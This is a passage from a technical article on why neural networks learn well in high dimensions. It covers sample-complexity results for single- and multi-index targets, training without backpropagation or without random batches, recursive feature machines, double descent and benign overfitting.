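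A network needs more than a nonzero overlap with θ to predict well. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) proved in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* that a two-layer network can reach a small test error on any single-index polynomial with about d examples. Some hidden units first reach a clear overlap with θ (Theorem 1), and further training brings such units close to θ (Theorem 2). The algorithm trains the hidden layer first, then the output weights. When training the hidden layer, it takes two steps on each batch and then partly undoes them to limit the noise. Each hidden unit has its own polynomial activation with random coefficients.

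Lee and colleagues tested a more ordinary setup too, with 1,024 ReLU units and gradient descent on one fixed batch. The test error on z³ − 3z became small with roughly d examples, whereas one-pass SGD did not even find the direction with more than d². The order of the methods for this target is therefore:

| Method | Examples needed | For d = 1,000 | Increase if d doubles | Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
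| Kernel or lazy network | d³ | 10⁹ | 8 times | Ghorbani and colleagues, Theorem 3 |
| One-pass SGD | d² | 10⁶ | 4 times | Ben Arous and colleagues, Theorems 1.3 and 1.4 |
| One-pass SGD, smoothed loss | d^1.5 | 32,000 | 2.8 times | Damian and colleagues (2023), Theorem 1 |
| SGD with reused batches | d | 1,000 | 2 times | Lee and colleagues, Theorems 1 and 2 |

These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which matter at d = 1,000. The square of log 1,000 is about 48, and the constant in the last row grows exponentially with the degree of the polynomial. The table reliably shows how the requirements grow with d, but it does not prove that the last method would beat the third at this dimension.

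### The generative exponent

The information exponent overstates a target's difficulty if transforming the labels can make the target easier to learn. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent as the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. Equivalently, it is the lowest degree k ≥ 1 for which the average of the degree-k Hermite polynomial of z over examples with the same label depends on that label.

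Every polynomial link function has a generative exponent of 1 or 2. A polynomial's largest labels occur only where |z| is large, so the examples with those labels are stretched out along θ. Bruna and Hsu credit Sitan Chen and Raghu Meka with a 2020 algorithm that uses such patterns and needs a number of examples proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors. The exponent is 2 if the polynomial is even, because z and −z then have the same label and no transformation of the label can separate them. This explains why both kinds of training failed on the fourth Hermite polynomial in the simulations of Dandi and colleagues, whose theory covers only a fixed number of steps. Lee and colleagues let the number of steps grow with d, so the overlap has time to grow.

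Some bounded functions have higher generative exponents, such as z²e^(−z²), whose exponent is 4. About d examples contain enough information to find θ, but Damian and colleagues give evidence that no efficient algorithm can find it with many fewer than d^(k/2) examples when the generative exponent k is above 2. For k = 4, that is d², or a million. They prove the limit for algorithms that rely on noisy averages of any function of x and y, and derive it for other efficient algorithms from a widely used conjecture. They also found an efficient algorithm that reaches the limit. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) uses the same exponent to classify single-index targets for two-layer networks. Lee and colleagues' guarantee is weaker when k is above 2, requiring about dᵏ⁻¹ examples, or 10⁹ for k = 4.

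### Several directions and staircases

In a multi-index model, finding one hidden direction can make the next much easier to find. Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be three unknown weighted sums of the inputs, and consider the target

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃

The linear term z₁ produces a strong gradient from the start. Once some hidden units respond to z₁, the product z₁z₂ acts like a linear term in z₂ with a known multiplier, so gradient descent can easily find the z₂ direction. It then finds z₃ from the last term in the same way. Abbe and colleagues introduced such staircase functions in 2021 for inputs of ±1 and later extended the theory to Gaussian inputs.

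The leap complexity of a target is the size of its hardest step. For products like these, it is the largest number of new directions that training must find at once:

- z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ has leap 1, because each term adds one direction.
- z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ has leap 2, because z₂ and z₃ appear only together.
- z₁z₂z₃ has leap 3, because no lower term offers a start.

More generally, the leap is the degree of the new part, so for a single direction it equals the information exponent. According to Bruna and Hsu, Abbe and colleagues established that about d^(leap−1) examples are enough for a certain class of generalised staircases and a suitable network. For leaps 1 and 2, the number required is roughly proportional to d. For d = 1,000, about a million examples are enough for the product with leap 3. During training on such targets, the loss stays flat for a while, then drops each time a new group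 of directions emerges.

Reusing batches also changes the classification here, because transformed labels can expose several directions together. With the best label transformation at each step, the hardest step has degree at most 2 for all polynomials, piecewise linear functions and regions bounded by several flat surfaces. Specialised algorithms can therefore learn these functions from roughly d examples. Until recently, the best general guarantee for an ordinary two-layer network required about d² examples.

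### Early training as power iteration

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, closed most of this gap in a paper first posted in November 2025. They start the hidden weights very close to zero and use an activation that is roughly quadratic there. While the network's output is still tiny, each gradient step then approximately multiplies a hidden unit's weights w by the same matrix:

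M = (1/n) · (ℓ₁x₁x₁ᵀ + … + ℓₙxₙxₙᵀ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs, and ℓᵢ is the derivative of the loss on example i when the output is zero. For the squared loss, ℓᵢ is proportional to the label. Repeatedly multiplying by the same matrix is called power iteration, and it magnifies the directions that the matrix stretches most.

With unlimited data, M would stretch vectors only along the hidden directions. With n examples, it also has noise of strength about √(d/n) in all the other directions. Suppose d = 1,000 and n = 16,000, so the noise has strength 0.25, and M has strength 1 in the strongest hidden direction and 0.5 in the weakest. At the start, only about 3% of the length of a unit's weight vector lies along the weakest hidden direction. Each step multiplies that part by 0.5 and the part outside the hidden directions by 0.25, so the ratio of the first to the second doubles.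 The two parts are about equal after five steps, and the first is about eight times larger after eight.

But the strongest direction gains as well. After eight steps it is 256 times as strong as the weakest, and eventually every hidden unit would point the same way. The training must therefore stop after enough steps to suppress the noise but before the weak directions disappear. Let κ be the ratio between the strongest and weakest hidden directions of M, which is 2 in this example. Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues guarantees success after T steps if the number of examples is at least of order

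d · log d · T² · κ^(2T) + d^(1+1/T) · κ²

As T grows, the noise shrinks, which lowers the second term, but the directions become unequal, which raises the first. With one step, the bound is of order d², as in the earlier work. The best T grows like √(log d), and with this choice the exponent of d approaches 1 as d goes to infinity.

It approaches 1 slowly. For d = 1,000 and κ = 2, with the unspecified constants set to one, the bound is lowest at two steps, where it requires about 570,000 samples. The estimate of "about d samples" is therefore more accurate in the limit of very large d than for any particular problem.

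The theorem also depends on several assumptions:

- The target is a polynomial whose degree and number of hidden directions stay fixed as d grows, and the labels have no noise.
- Training is layer-wise. Gradient descent first sets the hidden weights on one dataset, and then the output weights on another.
- The target has no generative staircase. After the loss has transformed the labels, every hidden direction must show up in M at once, without help from directions found earlier.
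- The activation has zero slope at zero, which rules out an ordinary ReLU, and the hidden layer trains for a number of steps chosen in advance.

The staircase condition is the most restrictive. It excludes targets in which some directions become visible only after others, and Zhang and colleagues don't know whether their result extends to those targets. The choice of loss can help with other targets. For a sum of two fourth-degree Hermite polynomials in different directions, the squared loss gives a matrix M with no signal. The Huber loss, which limits the influence of large errors, transforms the labels and restores the signal.

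Their main experiment used a more ordinary procedure, with the Adam optimiser and a standard random start. The target was x₁² + ½x₂², up to a scaling factor, and the network had four units that squared their inputs. As d increased, the number of examples needed became close to proportional to d. This is encouraging, although the squaring units were exactly suited to the quadratic target.

### From Gaussian inputs to real data

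Gaussian inputs make the calculations possible, but the results also hold for inputs that are close to Gaussian. Bruna and Hsu report that the account based on the information exponent holds when the input distribution is perfectly symmetric under rotation. When the exponent is 1 or 2, learning is also efficient for distributions within about 1/√d of Gaussian.

Photographs are much further from Gaussian, and their unequal variances help kernels, as Karkada and colleagues found. They also make gradient descent's search easier, but by less. Suppose that inputs with 1,000 variables vary equally in only 30 directions and that the target is z³ − 3z in one of these directions. A kernel then needs about 27,000 examples and one-pass SGD about 900, so the network's advantage shrinks from a factor of 1,000 to 30.

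High information exponents also require exact cancellations, which are unlikely in real data. If the inputs have a mean of 0.1 along the hidden direction instead of zero, z³ − 3z gains a linear part with a coefficient of 0.03, and its exponent drops from 3 to 1. But detecting a linear part that weak takes about d/0.03² examples, which is again about a million for d = 1,000. The exponents describe what happens as d grows without limit, so at a fixed d, the size of each Hermite coefficient matters as much as whether it is zero.

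*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that when the labels are very noisy, efficient algorithms may need far more data than the minimum, even for targets with a favourable generative exponent. A similar gap appears when the target is a sum of several hidden units and the learner has to tell their directions apart.

The restriction to two layers is harder to remove. A few weighted sums of pixels do not determine whether a photograph shows a dog, because moving the dog across the picture changes nearly all such sums. A more realistic model has the form g(Φ(x)), where Φ computes a few nonlinear features, such as whether an ear appears anywhere in the picture. Bruna and Hsu describe multi-index models as the special case in which Φ is linear. The proof by Ren and colleagues for artificial grammars covers nonlinear features, but it too assumes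 layer-by-layer training. In ordinary training all the layers change together, so a later layer must learn to combine features that are still changing.

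## Are backpropagation and stochastic gradients necessary?

The theorems about hidden directions assume some form of gradient descent, but they don't show that networks need backpropagation or random examples to handle high dimension. Researchers have trained some networks without backpropagation and others without random examples, and have built kernels that find the relevant directions using neither.

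### What backpropagation saves

The method of finite differences estimates the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter by changing that parameter slightly and evaluating the loss again. With P parameters, this takes P evaluations on top of the original one. Backpropagation computes all P derivatives in a single backward sweep.

The product of four weights, f = w₁w₂w₃w₄, shows how backpropagation saves computation. With weights of 2, 3, 0.5 and 4, the forward sweep computes and stores the running products 2, 6, 3 and 12. The backward sweep starts with a derivative of 1 at the output. At each multiplication, it multiplies the arriving derivative by the stored product of the earlier weights to get the current weight's derivative, and by the current weight to get the derivative it passes back.

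| Weight | Derivative arriving | Derivative for this weight | Derivative passed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₄ = 4 | 1 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| w₃ = 0.5 | 4 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 |
| w₂ = 3 | 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| w₁ = 2 | 6 | 6 | none |

Each forward multiplication leads to two backward ones, so both sweeps together take about three times the work of evaluating f. For a chain of a million weights, that is 3 million multiplications, while finite differences would need about 10¹². An ordinary network layer has the same ratio, because each weight takes part in one multiplication in the forward sweep and two in the backward sweep. Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved in 1983 that, for any function built from additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions, computing the function and all its derivatives takes at most about five times as many operations as computing the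 function alone. The main drawback is the memory needed to store intermediate values for the backward sweep.

This saving concerns computation per step. It doesn't reduce the number of examples a model needs.

### Training without derivatives

Evolution strategies train a model using only evaluations of its performance. At each step, the computer adds random noise to all P parameters, measures how well the altered model performs, and repeats this for N noise vectors, known as the population. It then moves the parameters along the average of the noise vectors, weighted by how well each altered model performed.

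This estimate points in the right direction on average, but when the population size N is much smaller than the number of parameters P, nearly all of it is noise. The cosine of its angle with the true gradient is about √(N/P). For a billion parameters and a population of 30, that is 0.00017, so the estimate is almost perpendicular to the gradient.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues nevertheless fine-tuned language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters using a population of 30. Earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more for models with at most a few million parameters. On Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target, the accuracy of a model with 3 billion parameters rose from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 32.5%. Reinforcement learning also estimates its gradient from noisy rewards,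 so this result doesn't show that evolution strategies can beat an exact gradient.

The small population can suffice if the loss curves appreciably in only a few directions. Noise in a flat direction does little harm, so what limits the step size is the total curvature over all directions. For an exact gradient, the limit is the largest curvature in any one direction. Evolution strategies therefore need more steps by a factor of about

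(total curvature / largest curvature) / N

If the loss curves equally in all P directions, this factor is P/N, or about 33 million for a billion parameters and N = 30. If it curves equally in 100 directions and is flat in the rest, the factor is about 3. Sadhika Malladi and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2023 for a related method. They suggested that pretraining, which was still done with backpropagation, makes fine-tuning easy in this sense.

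Training from scratch takes much larger populations. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, trained a language model that uses only integers, with populations of up to 1,048,576. Its test loss was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained with backpropagation and SGD. The two models had different architectures and number formats, so the comparison is weak evidence about the training methods. Sarkar and colleagues concluded that pretraining needs large populations and that methods with a single noise vector per step are unsuitable for it.

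To make such populations practical, they built the noise for each matrix of weights from a few short lists of random numbers. In the simplest case, a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights needs 2,000 random numbers instead of a million. For models with a billion parameters, this made training about a hundred times faster than ordinary evolution strategies. In their theory, the noise in each parameter must shrink faster than 1/√P for the update to approach the true gradient, because the noise vector is √P times longer than the noise in a single parameter and the loss is close to linear only over short distances.

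### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Least squares is a convex problem, meaning that the straight line between any two points on the graph of the loss never passes below the graph. For convex problems, a short argument bounds the number of steps SGD needs. Let θ\* be the best parameters, R the distance to them from the starting point, and G the typical length of a gradient computed from one example. A step with learning rate η and gradient g changes the squared distance to θ\* by

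−2η g·(θ − θ\*) + η²|g|²

Because the loss is convex, the first term is on average at least as negative as −2η times the excess loss, which is the amount by which the current loss exceeds the lowest one. The squared distance starts at R² and can't drop below zero, so the excess loss can't stay large for long. Over T steps, its average is at most R²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2, and the best choice of η makes this

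RG/√T

The number of parameters does not appear in this bound, but R and G may depend on it. For a polynomial with m terms, each of typical size one, the gradient is the prediction error times the list of all m terms, so G is about √m. Even if the best polynomial has only one non-zero weight, equal to 1, reaching an excess loss of 0.1 takes about 100m steps by this bound. For a cubic on small colour images, that is 484 billion steps. Rescaling the terms doesn't help, because making G smaller makes R larger by the same factor.

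The general guarantees are much weaker for neural networks because their losses are non-convex. Saeed Ghadimi and Guanghui Lan proved in 2013 that SGD finds a point with a gradient shorter than ε in about 1/ε⁴ steps, again without explicit dependence on P. But the gradient can also be short on a plateau where the network has learned nothing. In the search for the hidden direction of z³ − 3z with 1,000 inputs, the gradient's length is only about 0.001 at the random start.

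The gradient can also be small near a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. A small displacement in a falling direction grows by a constant factor at each step, so the algorithm usually escapes eventually. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) reviews the main results. The noise in SGD helps it escape saddles. Plain gradient descent also avoids them from almost every starting point, but they can slow it down greatly. Chi Jin and colleagues showed in 2017 that occasional random nudges remove most of this delay, so that the number of steps grows only as a power of log P.

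Escaping saddles still doesn't guarantee a low loss, because networks also have bad local minima. Geiping and colleagues note that specialised searches find these minima while gradient descent from ordinary starting weights does not, and they call this puzzling. Some theorems guarantee zero training loss for extremely wide networks, but the best-known proofs rely on the network staying close to the lazy regime, where it loses its advantage over a kernel.

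### A polynomial trained by SGD

For a polynomial, the derivative of the squared error with respect to a weight is twice the error times the corresponding term. SGD therefore takes one multiplication per weight to compute the output and one more for the derivative, which is about the same amount of computation per parameter as for a network.

The number of examples required also stays the same. If the weights start at zero, each SGD step adds a multiple of one example's list of terms to them, so the model is always a weighted sum of kernel similarities to the training examples. If the terms are scaled so that the kernel is rotation-invariant, the limit for such kernels applies, and learning a cubic takes on the order of d³ examples. Neither backpropagation nor SGD can change this, because neither changes the basis.

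Random sampling does remove a different curse of dimensionality, and it does so for polynomials too. In *Deep learning for solving dynamic economic models*, Maliar, Maliar and Winant (2021) minimise a loss that contains the square of an average over future shocks, such as random changes in each household's income. With 100 shocks and five possible values for each, a full grid has about 8 × 10⁶⁹ points. The square of an average equals the average product of two independent draws:

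(E[f(ε)])² = E[f(ε′) · f(ε″)]

Each training step can therefore use just two random draws of all the shocks, however many shocks there are, and the errors average out over many steps. Maliar and colleagues point out that their framework works with polynomials and splines as well as networks.

### Training without randomness

Many researchers have suspected that the noise in SGD leads networks to solutions that predict well on new data. Geiping and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and computing every gradient from all 50,000 training images.

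| Training method | Steps | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, 128 images per step | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| All images, otherwise the same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| All images, longer training with an adjusted learning rate | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same with a limit on the length of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same with a penalty and a higher learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |

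Most of the initial gap came from too few steps and unstable training, and a penalty on gradient size closed the rest. Earlier theory had shown that SGD with learning rate τ acts approximately as if the loss had an extra term, τ/4 times the average squared length of its small-batch gradients. Geiping and colleagues added this term explicitly as the penalty. It favours weights that suit every small group of images. Adding it to ordinary SGD made almost no difference, as one would expect if SGD already has this effect. Adding plain random noise to the full gradient did not work as a substitute, and in one case it reduced accuracy to 61.41%.

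These runs still flipped and shifted the images at random. A further test used ten altered copies of each image, prepared in advance, so that only the starting weights were random. Accuracy was 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same images. Randomness during training was therefore unnecessary for good predictions here, but full-batch training needed ten times as many passes through the data as SGD. SGD is useful in practice because a rough gradient from 128 images takes much less computation than an exact one from 50,000.

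Using all the examples at every step can even reduce the number needed. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, studied the single-index target z², where z = θ·x and x has d Gaussian inputs. At first, full-batch training needed on the order of d log d examples, as one-pass SGD does. For the loss they considered, full-batch training amounts to power iteration with a matrix. With unlimited data, this matrix stretches vectors by a factor of 6 along θ and 2 in directions perpendicular to θ. With limited data, one example with a very large label can dominate the matrix. For 1,000 inputs and 3,000 examples, the largest label is typically about 13, and that example alone stretches vectors along its own direction by a factor of about 2 × 13 × 1,000/3,000, or 8.7.

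Capping the quadratic at some value M solves this problem. Full-batch training then needs only on the order of d examples, while one-pass SGD still needs d log d for the same capped function. The gain is a factor of log d, about 7 for d = 1,000. The theorem's constant could easily outweigh this gain, because the required number of examples is a multiple of M⁴d, which is 4,096d for the cap of 8 in the simulations. In practice, though, ten examples per input were enough to reach a substantial overlap with θ.

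### Guessing the weights

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues trained networks without gradients, by drawing weights at random until the network classified every training example correctly. On tasks with very few training examples, these networks predicted new cases about as well as networks trained by SGD. This suggested that most weight settings that fit the data also predict well, and that the training method matters little.

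Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the comparison had put SGD at a disadvantage. They trained 2,000 small convolutional networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6%, close to the 82.8% of the guessed networks. Large weights make a network overconfident, so its loss and gradients become tiny as soon as it classifies the training images correctly, and training nearly stops. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The guessed networks did not improve with this change, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of a ReLU network by the same positive number doesn't change its classifications.

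When Peleg and Hein made the networks wider, SGD improved and guessing did not. When they made the networks deeper, both tended to get worse. They therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the effect of depth to the architecture, at least for such small training sets.

Even so, 82.8% is far better than chance, so the architecture itself is biased towards some useful functions. Teney and Hartmann (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, found that untrained networks with random weights are strongly biased towards certain functions, and traced these biases to components such as ReLUs and layer normalisation. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) proves that typical random networks that fit the data also predict well if a sufficiently narrow network generated the labels.

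Guessing works only for tiny problems. A random function has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching 16 binary labels, but only about a 1 in 10¹⁵⁰⁵¹ chance of matching 50,000. Gradients make the search practical for large training sets.

### A kernel that learns which directions matter

If changing the basis is what helps, a kernel should gain from it too. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, built such a kernel, the recursive feature machine (RFM). The published version appeared in *Science* in 2024. The method measures the distance between two inputs x and z with an adjustable matrix M:

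distance² = (x − z)ᵀ M (x − z)

The similarity of the two inputs falls exponentially with this distance. Training has the following steps:

1. Set M to the identity matrix, which gives the ordinary distance.
2. Fit a kernel regression by solving linear equations.
3. At each training example, compute the gradient of the fitted function with respect to the inputs. Multiply every pair of its entries to form a matrix, called the outer product.
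4. Average these matrices over the examples. The result, the average gradient outer product, becomes the new M.
5. Return to step 2 and repeat a few times.

Suppose a first fit with two inputs has an average squared slope of 4 in x₁ and 0.04 in x₂, and the products of the two slopes average to zero. In the next round, a difference in x₁ counts ten times as much as an equal difference in x₂. The method can also find directions that mix the inputs. If the fitted function depends only on θ·x, all its gradients point along θ, and the new distance depends only on differences along θ. These gradients are taken with respect to the inputs and follow from the kernel's formula, so the method needs no backpropagation through layers. Marian Hristache and colleagues had proposed a similar alternation between regression and gradients in 2001.

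Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on 553 photographs of aeroplanes and trucks, each with 27,648 values. They added a small star to one corner of each photograph, and its colour indicated the class. The first kernel fit classified all the training images correctly but only 55.8% of new ones. After a few rounds, M had concentrated on the star's pixels, and test accuracy reached 100%. The task is artificially easy once the method finds the star, but an ordinary kernel doesn't find it.

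On 121 tables of data with 29 inputs on average, the results were as follows:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| RFM | 85.37% |
| The same kernel without feature learning | 83.76% |
| Random forest | 81.96% |
| Neural network | 79.37% |

The RFM took 40 minutes for all the tables, and the networks took five hours. However, the fixed kernel already beat the networks by 4.4 points, and feature learning added only 1.6. A later version first splits the data with a tree, so that the relevant directions can differ between parts of the data. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and Belkin (2025), in *xRFM*, report that it performed best overall among 32 methods on 100 regression datasets, ahead of boosted trees and the pretrained network TabPFN.

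Networks may learn features in a similar way. For a trained layer with weights W, the matrix WᵀW shows which directions of its input the layer amplifies. Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared this matrix with the average gradient outer product at the same layer and found a median correlation above 0.85 on the 121 tables. Their proof that the two matrices are proportional covers only restricted settings, such as training one layer at a time, so for ordinary training the match is observed but not proved.

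Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, explain why the method can work with few examples. In May 2026 they proved that a kernel's gradients can reveal the relevant directions long before its predictions are accurate. One of their test targets has 100 inputs and, up to a constant factor in the second part, the form

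z + (z⁴ − 6z² + 3), where z = θ·x

When d = 100, a kernel needs on the order of d⁴ examples, or 100 million, to learn the fourth-degree part. It learns the linear part z, whose gradient is θ everywhere, from slightly more than d examples. The theorem guarantees recovery of the direction θ from about d^(1+δ) examples for any δ between 0 and 1, which is 1,000 for δ = ½. The second fit can then concentrate on that direction.

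The proof applies to inputs of ±1 and requires that the hidden directions don't depend too heavily on a few inputs. It covers the recovery of the directions and the first reweighting, but the improvement in the second fit is still a conjecture. In simulations, repeated rounds improved both the directions and the predictions. The theorem also requires the low-degree part of the target to involve every relevant direction. For z³ − 3z, the lowest part has degree three, so the theorem requires more than d³ examples, as many as an ordinary kernel, while SGD with reused batches needs about d.

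RFMs also reweight only the original inputs, so a single matrix M cannot build an eye detector from edge detectors. Radhakrishnan and colleagues leave the extension to convolutional networks and transformers to future work. An RFM solved modular arithmetic in *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), but *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) still aims to close a gap between RFMs and neural networks on mathematical tasks with corrupted data.

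The evidence indicates that having an adaptive basis (the bottom row of the two-by-two table) matters more than the fitting method (the columns). A polynomial trained by SGD still has a fixed basis, so it stays in the top row and needs as much data as before. An RFM solves linear equations but uses the outputs to reshape its basis, which puts it at the bottom left. Networks with trained hidden units, at the bottom right, are still the only methods in the table with strong results on photographs and text, where useful features have several layers. Backpropagation matters there because it adjusts all the layers together, using about three times the computation needed to run the network.

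## Why do surplus parameters not ruin the fit?

Surplus parameters do much less harm than classical statistics predicts, even to polynomials. Networks often have more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the data exactly. In the classical theory, such a model should do badly on new data because it has enough freedom to fit the noise in the labels as well as the pattern. Networks do have that freedom, as Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 when they gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels and standard image networks learned them all. High-degree polynomials have it too, as the Runge phenomenon shows.

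### Double descent with two data points

Suppose the target is the constant 1, and two noisy measurements give 1.1 at x = 0 and 0.9 at x = 0.1. We fit a weighted sum of Legendre polynomials by least squares. With one term, the fit is the average of the measurements, which here equals the target. With two terms, the fit is the line through both points, 1.1 − 2x, which reaches 3.1 at x = −1.

With three or more terms, infinitely many polynomials pass through both points. A common choice is the minimum-norm solution, whose squared weights have the smallest sum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that gradient descent started near zero selects this solution without an explicit penalty. This happens because the weights never move in a direction that has no effect on the training outputs.

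The table gives the average squared error over inputs evenly spread between −1 and 1.

| Number of terms | Error |
|---|---|
| 0 (always predict zero) | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.17 |
| 21 | 0.19 |
| 1,001 | 0.32 |

The error falls, rises until the model can just fit the data exactly, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues made it widely known in 2019, although physicists had described it thirty years earlier. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) illustrates it with Legendre polynomials of degree 1 to 50.

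*Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (McKelvey, 2023) explains the peak by the smallest singular value of the matrix Φ, in which each row lists one example's terms. The reciprocal of this value is the largest factor by which fitting can magnify errors in the outputs into errors in the weights. With two terms, the rows (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) are nearly parallel, and the factor is 14. More terms make the rows easier to tell apart, and with 21 terms the factor is 1.8. Extra terms also can't increase the minimum norm, because giving them zero weight recovers the old solution.

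The second descent doesn't always reach a lower error than the first. Here the constant model is still the best, and beyond about ten terms the error slowly rises again, reaching 0.5 at a degree of about a million.

### The choice of basis and norm

The interpolation threshold is the point at which the model can just fit the data exactly. Below it, least squares gives the same polynomial in any basis. Above it, the minimum-norm fit depends on the basis, because the same polynomial has different weights, and therefore a different norm, in different bases. Wein and Wojtowytsch (2026), in *The Double Descent and Runge Phenomena in Overparametrized Polynomial Interpolation*, proved that with Chebyshev polynomials this fit tends to zero between the data points as the degree grows, whatever the target. A constant usually approximates the target better. They conjecture that the same happens with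 Legendre polynomials, but much more slowly.

To see why in a small case, suppose the target is again the constant 1, measured without noise at −1, 0 and 1. The Chebyshev polynomials of degree 4, 8, 12 and so on also equal 1 at all three points, so they fit the data as well as the constant does. Minimising the sum of squared weights divides the total weight equally among the constant and these polynomials. With degrees up to 40, there are eleven of them, including the constant, and each gets a weight of 1/11. Between the data points they mostly cancel, and at x = 0.5 the fit is 0.05 instead of 1.

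If we now multiply the squared weight on degree k by 1 + k² before adding up, the constant gets 91% of the total weight, and the fit at x = 0.5 is 0.89. In a companion paper, Wein and Wojtowytsch found double descent with a scaled Chebyshev basis of this kind, on a target similar to Runge's.

Plain powers behave differently again, and how well they fit depends on the target. Wein and Wojtowytsch proved that high-degree fits with the smallest sum of absolute weights stay close to the target if it is a power series with no negative coefficients, such as e^(3x−3), and the data points are suitably placed. In their experiments, fits to |x| and the Runge function showed large swings near the ends of the interval, even with data at Chebyshev points, where ordinary interpolation is guaranteed to converge.

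### Fitting noise without much harm

Benign overfitting means fitting noisy training data exactly and still predicting well. In 2020, Peter Bartlett and colleagues worked out when linear regression does this. Roughly, a few strong features must capture the pattern, while a great many weak ones absorb the noise.

Suppose a model fits 100 noisy measurements of a constant. It has one constant feature and a million weak ones, which behave like independent random numbers with a variance of one millionth each. Together, the weak features can match any residual at the training points. At a new input, their contributions nearly cancel, adding an error of about 1% of the noise's size. The constant feature contributes 99% of the measurements' average, so the prediction is almost equal to that average.

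The review *Deep learning* (2021) covers many results of this kind, but none that supports using deeper networks. Benign overfitting may also be a poor description of networks used in practice. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, cite growing evidence that ReLU networks don't overfit benignly when labels are noisy. They add that gradient descent takes many steps to fit noisy labels exactly, so practical training often stops before reaching that point.

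### A polynomial of degree 150

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this behaviour is peculiar to networks. The main example is a polynomial in one variable of degree 150, with a penalty that rises with the degree:

loss = data misfit + γ⁰w₀² + γ¹w₁² + γ²w₂² + …, where γ > 1

With γ = 2, the penalty on a weight for x¹⁰ is 1,024 times the penalty on the same weight for the constant term. The fit therefore uses high powers only where low powers can't match the data. The same model fits simple data with a simple curve, follows more complicated data reasonably well, and can pass through pure noise.

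Wilson also compared polynomials of degree 2 and 15 with a penalised polynomial of degree 15, on three targets and many training set sizes. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the others in every case. The penalty is an example of what Wilson calls a soft inductive bias, which favours some solutions over others without ruling any out.

This shows that polynomials don't have to overfit just because they have many terms, but it doesn't address the number of terms in high dimension. The polynomial of degree 150 has 151 terms, while a cubic on small colour images has 4.84 billion, nearly all of degree three. A penalty based on degree treats all those degree-three terms alike, so it can't pick out the few combinations that matter. If the penalty favours no direction, the limit for rotation-invariant kernels still applies. Wilson lists representation learning among the features that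 do distinguish networks from other models.

So a useful bias has to do more than prevent wild swings. Theorists have proposed several that networks might have.

### Low frequencies first

In 2019 Nasim Rahaman and colleagues trained ReLU networks on sums of sine waves and found that the networks learned the slow waves first, even when the fast ones were larger. In the lazy regime, this happens because the error along each of the kernel's eigenfunctions shrinks at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue, and slow waves usually have larger eigenvalues. Ronen Basri and colleagues showed that, for inputs on a circle, the training time of a two-layer network grows as the square of the frequency. A wave with ten oscillations therefore takes about 100 times as long to learn as a wave with one. Stopping training early leaves out fast variation, which often includes much of the noise.

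This bias is a problem when fine detail matters. In 2020, Matthew Tancik and colleagues trained networks to give the colour of an image at any pair of coordinates, and the resulting images were blurred. The images became sharp when they gave the networks sines and cosines of the coordinates at many frequencies instead of the coordinates themselves.

A preference for low frequencies also does little by itself to overcome high dimension, where low-frequency waves are as numerous as polynomial terms, as in Barron's lower bound for fixed bases. Kernels have the same preference, so it can't explain why networks outperform them.

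### Low rank in deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in a row, with no nonlinear function between them. It can represent only linear functions, but it trains differently from ordinary linear regression. Theorists can solve the equations for its training, and Simon and colleagues count it among the models that give insight into real networks.

With two layers, suitable starting weights and inputs of equal variance, the product of the matrices splits into independent components. Let s be the current strength of one component and s\* its strength in the target. Under gradient descent with very small steps,

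ds/dt = 2s(s\* − s)

The factor s appears because each layer's gradient is multiplied by the other layer's weights. Small components therefore grow slowly at first, at a rate set by s\*.

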